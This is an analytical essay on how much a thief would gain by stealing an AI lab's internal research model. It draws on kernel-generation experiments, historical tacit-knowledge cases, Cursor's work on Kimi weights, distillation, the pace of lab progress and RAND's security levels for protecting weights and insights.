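If the thief gets only the weights, kernels are the easiest missing part to test, because a computer can quickly check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs. *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude models an operation to speed up and an Nvidia B200 chip, with no expert advice on kernels. The resulting kernels beat human-maintained open libraries on 8 of 10 operations, running between 1.14 and 2.34 times as fast. A specialised harness with built-in expert knowledge gave no overall gain for kernels that had to handle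 one input size, but it helped for those that had to handle many.

The models did worst on the forward pass of the latest FlashAttention, one of the operations experts have worked on most. Their kernels ran at 0.77 times the speed of the expert version. Oliaro and colleagues had similar trouble with an older version of FlashAttention. They built an autonomous agent with documentation, performance measurements and a store of past lessons, but after 62 hours its kernel was only half as fast as the experts'. A simpler agent, which a person occasionally asked short questions, reached 1.13 times the experts' speed.

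The people supplied no code. They sent 162 messages over the project, while the agent used its tools about 11,500 times. The large gains followed questions that led it to re-examine a supposed limit or look at another part of the system. The two agents differed in other ways, so the questions may not explain the entire gap. But the result fits the evidence on research judgement in section 3, and a recipient with even a few people who know what to ask could get much more from the model.

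Moving to different chips no longer looks like a serious obstacle. In *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Claude models designed kernels by measuring an existing one without reading its code. The results matched or beat the reference in 25 of 29 tests on Nvidia chips. By the end of October 2026, the system's kernels also ranked first on public leaderboards for three of Huawei's Ascend chips. A recipient with Chinese chips would have little use for an American lab's Nvidia kernels, but could have a model write new ones for those chips.

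All of these experiments used models that anyone can pay to use, and ForgeKernel's software is public, so a recipient could get this help without stealing anything. The evidence therefore weakens the idea that specialised software protects a lab's lead, but adds little to the case that a stolen model is valuable.

Larger systems are harder to rebuild than kernels, but a recipient would have free software to start from. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) lists free software for both main stages of training: Megatron Core for pretraining across many chips and verl for reinforcement learning. Another free system, *PithTrain* (2026), is kept small so that coding agents can navigate it. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes agents at LinkedIn that already write new models and improve old ones, but they work inside a training platform the company already had,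 which is an easier task than building one.

Software for very large clusters is the hardest case, because many of its faults appear only at full size. Meta's engineers wanted to repeat their failure-recovery tests at 100,000 GPUs to filter out chance variation, but they couldn't afford the extra runs. To check that the new recovery method did not harm the trained model, they experimented on 256 GPUs and extrapolated. A stolen model could write a recovery system from Meta's published design, but the recipient could find out whether it worked only by running it on tens of thousands of chips and paying for the computing time lost whenever it failed.

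## What happened when others obtained part of a developer's capacity?

Nobody has publicly reported a case in which someone stole an internal research model and used it to do research. But outsiders have obtained part of an organisation's capacity without the rest. Some got only documents, while others got finished weights, a model's answers or experienced staff.

### Laser builders who had only the papers

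In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory ran the first one in 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of official secrecy. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the basic version could build another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

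Collins used the case to show the importance of tacit knowledge, but scientists were deliberately withholding some of the missing knowledge. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always proves you have done something but never contains enough for others to do it. Another scientist said he told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth. A thief reading a lab's private experiment logs would find less of this deliberate vagueness.

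The builders did not know which details mattered, and a thief would face the same problem. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a recipient found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this information would have saved about six months and £2,000.

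A model trained on a lab's records could pass on needless precautions in the same way, but unlike a journal article, it could also suggest a cheaper alternative and test it. In AI research, the equivalent of the banister rail is often a change to a few lines of code, which an agent can try overnight if the experiment is small.

Written instructions can also improve. A later article on the TEA laser included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements. Some skills take much longer to spread. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of sapphire that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge.

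Equipment can eventually replace some of this skill. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Someone who steals a model's weights is more like the buyer of that machine than the reader of a paper, because the weights work as soon as they run on suitable chips.

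### Bomb designs without the designers

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that bomb-making depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability if one generation of designers failed to train the next. Their best-known evidence comes from espionage. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it.

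The Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The four years therefore reflect a shortage of material as well as a shortage of skill. The case doesn't show how much of the delay each caused, or how long the Soviet programme would have taken without Fuchs. In AI, chips are comparable to plutonium, and a recipient without enough of them would be slow no matter what it had stolen.

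Several of Britain's scientists had worked on the American bomb, and Fuchs was available to the British programme. The programme still took longer than the original project and produced a noticeably different design. According to news reports, China may have given Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If the reports are right, Dennis says, the gift seems to have had little effect on how quickly Pakistan built its own bomb.

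Even the American physicists had underestimated the engineering. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory allowed for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The staff had to learn how to shape plutonium, cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, and set off every part of the explosive shell at almost the same moment.

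The effect of skill is easier to isolate at Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory founded in 1952. Its designers had access to all of Los Alamos's explicit knowledge and did not have to create a nuclear industry from nothing. Their first two tests failed, one so badly that it did not destroy the tower that held the bomb. Livermore had chosen new designs and materials, so these failures don't show that it couldn't have copied an existing bomb. But they suggest that access to an organisation's files is a poor substitute for experience when the recipient wants to make something new, as an AI lab does when it develops its next model.

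Weapons designers also have simulation programs, some a million lines long, that resemble an internal research model in one respect. They combine established physics with the results of past tests. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs account for 95% of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. According to Dennis, 10% to 30% of American nuclear tests checked the programs' predictions. An excellent astrophysicist took about ten years to become a creative weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people with that level of judgement.

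A thief who took the simulation software would therefore still have needed designers who knew when to distrust it. Unlike those programs, an internal research model can propose a design, notice an odd result and plan another test. Section 3 described evidence that people still help with these tasks, and that models often don't check whether an improvement is real.

The definitions MacKenzie and Spinardi use also fit a trained model badly. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes them as defining explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge lacks both properties. A model's weights may contain skills that nobody has put into words, yet anyone with access can copy the file. The historical cases support the idea that know-how is hard to move, but they date from when unwritten know-how existed only in people.

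### East Germany's industrial spying

The laser and bomb cases each involve a few laboratories. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) measured the effects of stolen information across the East German economy. East Germany's foreign intelligence service received 189,725 pieces of information from its informants between 1970 and 1989, and its database of this information survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson used keywords to match each piece to an industry, then tested whether industries that received more information caught up faster with their West German counterparts.

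Spying raised East Germany's total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, relative to West Germany's. Without it, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In a 2017 version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson estimated an effect equivalent to about 6% on the same measure.

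The gain was useful, but West Germany was still almost three times as productive in 1989. In electronics and computing, the industry East Germany spied on most, West German productivity rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. The 2017 estimates suggest that espionage slowed the widening of this gap, and that without it West German productivity would have been 6.6 times as high by 1989.

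Most of the benefit came from a few items. Intelligence staff graded the quality of what they received, and the 2.8% of graded items rated "very valuable" had by far the largest effect on productivity. This fits the point in section 2 that a lab's most valuable secrets may take up very little space.

Spying also helped most where East Germany was already close to the West. The estimated effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap was about six times the effect in the quarter with the second-largest gap. The effect in the quarter with the largest gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson think engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to use what the spies sent them.

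This seems to conflict with section 4's worked example, in which a state with many chips and few skilled researchers gains more than a rival lab. But East Germany stole documents, which only skilled people could use, whereas an internal research model supplies some of that skill. If the model can read a stolen training script, adapt it to different chips and find the errors, the recipient needs fewer experts. How many fewer is unknown, and the recipient would still need the chips.

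The stolen information hurt East Germany's own research, as industries that received more of it went on to apply for fewer patents. In an interview that OODA Loop quotes, Meyersson calls espionage "a way to keep up" rather than a way to become a world leader. A country that relied on a stolen model might also stop training its own researchers. But unlike stolen blueprints, the model could do original research, so the effect on the country's research could go either way.

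### Cursor and the weights of Kimi K2.5

AI provides much closer comparisons, because some developers publish their models' weights. In March 2026, the American coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2, which it built on Kimi K2.5, a model the Chinese lab Moonshot AI had released less than two months earlier. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

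Kimi's weights gave Cursor a model with 1.04 trillion parameters that it didn't have to train from scratch, but Cursor did not get Moonshot's training data, staff or clusters. The Cursor Research Team (2026) reports in *Composer 2 Technical Report* that Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large collection of text that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on software tasks, in settings that closely copied real sessions with Cursor's product.

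The table gives scores from tests that Cursor ran itself. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' work, and the other two are public coding tests. Composer 1.5 is Cursor's previous model.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

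On CursorBench, Kimi did worse than the model Cursor already had. The downloaded weights became valuable to Cursor only after further training, which produced Composer 2, a model close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The improvement was largest on Cursor's own kind of work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the improvement almost disappears if we use Moonshot's reported score of 73.0 for Kimi instead of Cursor's lower measurement.

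Cursor also needed know-how that did not come with the weights. When it used a fast, approximate form of division with one compact number format, training broke down after roughly a hundred steps, though the same shortcut worked with another format. During reinforcement learning, Cursor ran chips in three regions and managed hundreds of thousands of small virtual computers per cluster, in which copies of the model attempted tasks. A company without a comparable system could have downloaded the same weights and achieved much less.

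*Introducing Composer 2.5* says Cursor built its next version from the same Kimi weights, with 25 times as many artificial training tasks. According to Cursor, 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% was Moonshot's original training, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot.

Cursor's Composer 2.5 matched Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on two coding tests, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. It cost less than a dollar per task, while its competitors cost up to eleven dollars. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. A recipient with good data and a lot of computing power can therefore overtake the developer whose weights it uses, at least in one field.

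To compete more broadly, Cursor stopped relying on Kimi and trained a model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The model had 1.5 trillion parameters and was trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026). The companies built it to rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*). It came out in July as Grok 4.5, the first model SpaceXAI had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) named access to SpaceX's chips as the main benefit.

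Cursor's experience suggests that someone with stolen weights could quickly turn them into a good specialised model. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could keep up with the original lab's research. Cursor built a product from Kimi, and its technical report does not measure how much research Kimi did for the company, which is what matters for an internal research model.

### Answers without the weights

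Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The copier gets neither the weights nor the code, and learns only from the answers to the questions it asks. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

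Those numbers measure how much the three companies asked, not how much their models improved. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 gives a better idea of what distillation can do, because DeepSeek distilled its own model. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, which allowed it to solve 72.6% of problems from a mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead solved only 47.0%.

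A weaker model can therefore learn a great deal from a stronger one's answers, at much lower cost than discovering the same methods through practice. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were about sixteen times the number of DeepSeek's own examples, and the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek were less than a fifth of that number. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek had selected its own examples for quality. The R1 paper also concluded that going beyond the current limits of AI might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

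The Chinese developers could copy Claude only because Anthropic sells access to it. Outsiders cannot normally query an internal research model. But someone who stole its weights could query it as much as their chips allowed, with no company watching for suspicious accounts. They could also see the probability the model assigned to every possible next token, which is more useful for training a smaller model than the chosen answer alone. A recipient short of chips could use this access to train a smaller model that needs fewer chips to run.

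Capabilities may also pass through several companies. Cursor built Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Anthropic's accusation is right, some of Claude's skill may have reached Cursor through Moonshot, although nobody has measured how much.

### DeepSeek and the value of good methods

DeepSeek is the main example of a lab that came close to the frontier with much less compute than its American rivals. According to its technical report, training DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 took 2.788 million GPU-hours (the running time of all the chips added together). The run used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had modified to meet American export rules. At $2 per GPU-hour, it cost about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, which the previous sections suggest are usually the larger expense.

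Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a much lower cost. He thought this was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs. On that reading, DeepSeek's methods were very good but only kept it on the trend that other labs were already following. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

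How much DeepSeek relied on other developers' models is disputed. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though web pages in its training data might have contained some. Anthropic's accusation followed in 2026.

This dispute is mainly about where the models' skills came from. Access to a chatbot's answers would not explain DeepSeek's efficiency, because those answers reveal little about how to coordinate 2,048 chips or design a more efficient form of attention. DeepSeek published many of those methods, and others adopted them. For example, Composer 2's training used DeepEP, DeepSeek's free software for moving data between chips.

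DeepSeek's example supports the view that know-how matters, but weakens the claim that a rival needs to steal a model to get it. Its skilled team made up for much of its disadvantage in chips with public research, its own ideas and perhaps some distillation. The example is weaker evidence about recipients without such a team. A stolen research model might supply some of the missing skill, but no weak organisation is known to have matched DeepSeek by obtaining weights.

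### People without the weights

Of these cases, staff moves are the closest to moving a worker. Experienced researchers bring judgement, habits and memories of failed experiments, and can explain any of it when a colleague asks, but they are not allowed to take their former employer's files or models.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven people, many from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its first model came out within about four months of the company's launch but was well behind the leading ones. In 2024 xAI built a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 122 days and trained Grok 3 there. When Grok 3 was released in February 2025, about a year and a half after the company's launch, it matched the leading models on several tests.

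Skilled recruits and abundant chips can evidently produce a leading lab without another lab's weights. But xAI gained both at once, so its case doesn't show how much each contributed. They also didn't make xAI self-sufficient. After xAI became part of SpaceX, it turned to Cursor for its next major model, and Cursor said the two companies were combining their data and training techniques. 鲍 reported in *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5* that SpaceX was buying Cursor for $60 billion in shares at the time. Cursor's users and experience were apparently worth a very large price to a company that already had chips and researchers.

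Meta is a better test of what people add, because it already had vast computing power when its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. That summer it formed a superintelligence group and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, offering some of them very large pay packages. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said its rebuilt methods could match the performance of a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the training compute.

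If Meta's figure is right, about nine months of work by a new team was worth more than a tenfold increase in training chips. The recruits don't deserve all the credit, because Meta also kept many existing staff, invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, and could learn from a year of other labs' publications. According to a July 2026 headline from the outlet that published 鲍's article, Meta's AI chief said that a newer model had caught up with GPT-5.5, and Mark Zuckerberg said that AI progress had been slow.

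Meta's recruits could learn its systems, argue with colleagues and change direction when an idea failed. A stolen model would have to do the same in an unfamiliar organisation, and the Epoch AI evidence in section 1 suggests that current models fall short of good employees. But a recipient could run thousands of copies of a model, while each recruit could do only one person's work.

### What a worker would change

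The recipients that did best already had most of what they needed. Cursor had users, training systems and engineers, and it used Kimi as a strong base model. Meta had chips and an existing organisation, and hired people who could use them better. Recipients that lacked several things, such as the early Soviet bomb programme, took years even with excellent documents. This fits the resources view and makes the capacity claim least plausible for a recipient that has only the weights. But the pattern may be exaggerated, because companies that download a model and fail to improve it rarely publish a report.

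It also mattered whether recipients could use what they obtained immediately or had to build something from it. Cursor could run Kimi immediately, but the laser builders and Soviet scientists had only descriptions and had to build what they described. A stolen research model would also work immediately, but the thief would still have to rebuild the lab's research capacity around it.

Nobody in these cases obtained a worker that could be copied and could also explain what it knew, run experiments and help improve itself. The laser builders had questions they could not answer from documents. Cursor's report describes Kimi as a model to train, and people who used distillation got a model's answers but not the model itself. The researchers who joined xAI and Meta could do the work but could not be copied.

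The cases may therefore overstate how long a recipient of a capable research model would need to acquire missing skills. They are a better guide to delays caused by missing equipment, since even an excellent researcher cannot replace a large cluster. Such a model might have made the most difference at Livermore. The laboratory had money, materials and Los Alamos's files, but its designers had never built a bomb.

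## How long would a stolen snapshot stay useful?

Cursor built two versions of its coding model on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot kept working, and by December 2026 it had released Kimi K3.1 Pro. A stolen snapshot would fall behind in the same way, because it holds only what the model had learned when the snapshot was taken, while the lab keeps learning.

Specific recipes probably lose their value fastest. A training setting that suits one model may not suit the next, and a trick stops being an advantage once rivals have it too. Research judgement should last longer, since most of the benefit of the experiment records in section 3 came from lessons that carried over between set-ups. A snapshot's general ability does not decay, so a model that can write a fast kernel today will still be able to write one in 2028, but its advantage over other models can disappear quickly. If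 experimental taste keeps doubling every three months, as in section 3, a snapshot that matches the best model's taste in January could have half as much as the best model by April.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of a lab's pace. METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

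Their main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. A year-old snapshot is therefore about as far behind as a two-year-old one used to be.

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
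|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it is. METR warns that the benchmarks are close to saturated and that gains on well-specified tasks may not carry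 over to open-ended work. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR asked separately how much faster progress had become and how much of the increase was due to AI. PyTorchKR gives the hypothetical example of a quantity that used to double every year, now grows ninefold a year, and would triple each year without AI. It grows about 3.2 times as fast as before (log 9 ÷ log 2), but only twice as fast as it would without AI (log 9 ÷ log 3). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

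Someone who stole the model could get only the part due to AI. On a rough reading, that is about 11 points a year (80% of the 14 extra points), which leaves 18 of the 29 points to Anthropic's staff, chips and everything else. Even the 11 points depend on Anthropic's researchers directing the model, since METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

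The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts that AI help is the main cause of Anthropic's twofold speed-up. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, so theirs may be the same gain arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the earlier acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a type of task that reinforcement learning had not focused on. If nostalgebraist is right, a thief in 2025 would have gained more from the recipe for reinforcement learning than from a model that helps with research. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but outsiders cannot check how well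 that evidence answers the objection.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of loss on its held-out code suggests an even sharper change. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham plotted 13 models by release date and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit.

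That unreleased model scored 0.029 better than GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI would have needed about sixteen months to make that much progress at the old rate, but needs only about ten weeks at the new one. A stolen copy of the internal model would therefore stay ahead of OpenAI's public models for much less time than it would have at the old rate.

OpenAI's test set is small, and Mowshowitz notes that the company may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The loss is averaged per token, so longer tokens can raise it even if the model is no worse. An uncorrected change could therefore hide some of the early progress and exaggerate the later acceleration.

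The steep part of the curve may also have a less dramatic cause than AI-driven research. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the jump is mostly delayed progress, and the pace may not last. Someone who stole a model just before the jump would have found it outdated within months, unless the lab had already trained it on the research behind the jump.

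Loss also reflects only one source of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's test, although they are nearly three years apart. Judged by loss alone, a base model stolen in 2023 would have seemed nearly current in late 2025, but the released models built on OpenAI's newer base models were far more capable by then. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 have similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A recipient with enough compute and good training tasks can therefore keep an old snapshot useful by training it further, as Cursor did with Kimi.

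The two measures of pace also conflict. OpenAI's loss breaks sharply from its trend in 2026, but broader capability indexes do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use extra output. Until someone settles the question, the sevenfold figure is a poor guide to how quickly a whole model goes out of date, and METR's twofold figure is a better one.

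### Shelf life

RAND uses the term "shelf life" for how long an algorithmic insight stays valuable. Independent discovery can end it without a leak. OpenAI's advantage in reasoning models, for example, appeared in the second half of 2024, and DeepSeek published a method for training such models in January 2025. The secret lasted only months, but if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic did not get the full benefit until late 2025.

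Several companies have also made pretraining much more efficient. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by the AI company Magic, reports a gain of more than tenfold for Magic itself, and estimates gains of 2.5-fold for Kimi K3 and 3.3-fold for Meta's Muse Spark over the older Kimi K2. The companies may have used quite different methods, but a thief with a secret recipe for a threefold gain would still have faced competition from developers with good recipes of their own.

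A stolen model's general ability is an advantage only until an open-weight model matches it. After that, only the stolen model's private knowledge is still useful. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two other estimates of this lag, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) covers cybersecurity.

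| What the estimate compares | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall score, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo's overall score, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's general index, average gap (Mozilla) | About 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

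Mozilla derived the 4.4-month lag from METR's data. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the task length closed models could manage doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag is 5.5 × log₂ 1.74 months. For open models, the length doubled every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla says the gap resets with each round of releases, so a smooth extrapolation is probably wrong.

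All of these estimates compare open models with released ones, and an internal research model is further ahead. If it leads the public frontier by about two months, as OpenAI's appeared to in November based on the loss figures, open models would match its general ability in roughly five to nine months. The upper end may be more realistic for AI research, because open models seem to trail further in a specialised field such as cybersecurity than overall. Nobody appears to have measured how far they trail in AI research itself.

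### Does a faster frontier make a theft more or less valuable?

The faster the frontier moves, the sooner a stolen snapshot becomes obsolete. But if the frontier is moving faster because models help with research, the snapshot also helps its holder build a successor, so the theft can stay valuable long after the stolen model is out of date.

If the recipient starts level with the lab and then progresses at half the lab's rate, it gains 14.5 points a year when the lab gains 29. The last column of the table assumes that progress compounds, with every 30 points gained (an illustrative figure) doubling the holder's pace. After gaining A points, the lab progresses at 29 × 2^(A/30) points a year. The recipient, once it has also gained A points, progresses at half the rate the lab had at that level.

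| Time since the theft | Gap at a steady pace | Gap if progress compounds |
|---|---|---|
| At the theft | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 7.3 points | 9.7 points |
| 12 months | 14.5 points | 30.3 points |

In either case, the recipient takes a year to get where the lab was after six months. Compounding makes the stolen model more valuable to the recipient, which gains 17.7 points in the year instead of 14.5. But it helps the lab more, so six months of delay comes to represent twice as large a gap in capability.

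Falling behind the lab does not mean the theft has stopped paying. The recipient is still better off as long as its model beats the best one it could have downloaded. Suppose open models stay six months behind the lab's internal frontier, and the recipient progresses at a fraction f of the lab's rate. Open models then catch up with it after 6 ÷ (1 − f) months:

| Recipient's rate as a share of the lab's | Months until open models catch up |
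|---|---|
| 0 (it uses the snapshot unchanged) | 6 |
| 25% | 8 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 75% | 24 |

The recipient's compute therefore affects how long its advantage lasts as well as how large it is. The state with large clusters in section 4, which would work at 62–70% of the lab's rate, would stay ahead of open models for 16 to 20 months.

A fixed fraction is probably too generous, though, because capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Cotra (2026) explains this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a post about METR's assessment, which she did not work on. She estimates that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double without more compute. Under section 4's formula with σ = 1, labour then has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

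Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. Cotra therefore thinks Anthropic may now need about a tenfold increase in labour, and more later, to maintain its new pace. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, but METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence.

A frozen snapshot gives only a temporary boost, because the help it provides stays the same while the problems get harder. The thief's progress would speed up and then slow again. To keep the faster pace, the thief has to train better models of its own, and the lab will usually train equally good ones first because it has a better model at every date. The thief gets compounding growth only if it has the chips and staff to turn the snapshot into a successor before the boost wears off.

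### Models that a lab keeps updating

A lab could keep training its internal research model on new experiments, code and discussions. If it did this once a year, a model stolen on a random date would be six months out of date on average, compared with two weeks if it did this monthly. More frequent updates would give the thief more knowledge, but the added knowledge would be the kind that goes out of date fastest, such as which of this month's experiments had failed.

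There is little public evidence that any lab does this. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, points out that two of the internal models on METR's chart of Anthropic's scores have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, Anthropic keeps several closely related versions of a model, as any developer might while finishing a release. This does not show what Anthropic trained them on, or that it updates them continually.

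Recent ideas are also hard to train into a model and easy to retrieve, for the reasons in section 2. Labs may therefore find it easier to update the files their agents search and retrain the weights only occasionally.

Frequent updates would matter most if the thief could keep its access. A year after a single theft, a recipient working at half the lab's rate would be six months behind. If it could copy the lab's current weights every six months, it would never be more than three months behind.

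## How strongly should internal research models be protected?

A lab has to decide how strongly to guard an internal research model without knowing how much a thief would gain from it. It therefore has to weigh the fairly certain drawbacks of protection against a loss from theft that it can only guess at.

### RAND's separate levels for weights and insights

RAND grades protection by the kind of attack it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish five kinds by the people, time and money behind them, and assign a security level (SL) to each.

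| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and the lab's own staff | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
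| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A disloyal employee already has access, so they need much less money than the third row suggests. For the top level, RAND says only that the defences would plausibly stop most attacks.

RAND applies the scale separately to weights and to insights, because the same level requires different measures for each. A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, and RAND's level 2 for weights already bans them from laptops. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. At level 2 for insights, a lab shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3 it sets up formal compartments with codewords and bans personal devices from AI research. At level 4 it also restricts foreign travel and disconnects the systems that handle the most sensitive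 insights from the internet. At level 5 it bans remote work and may require staff to live on site.

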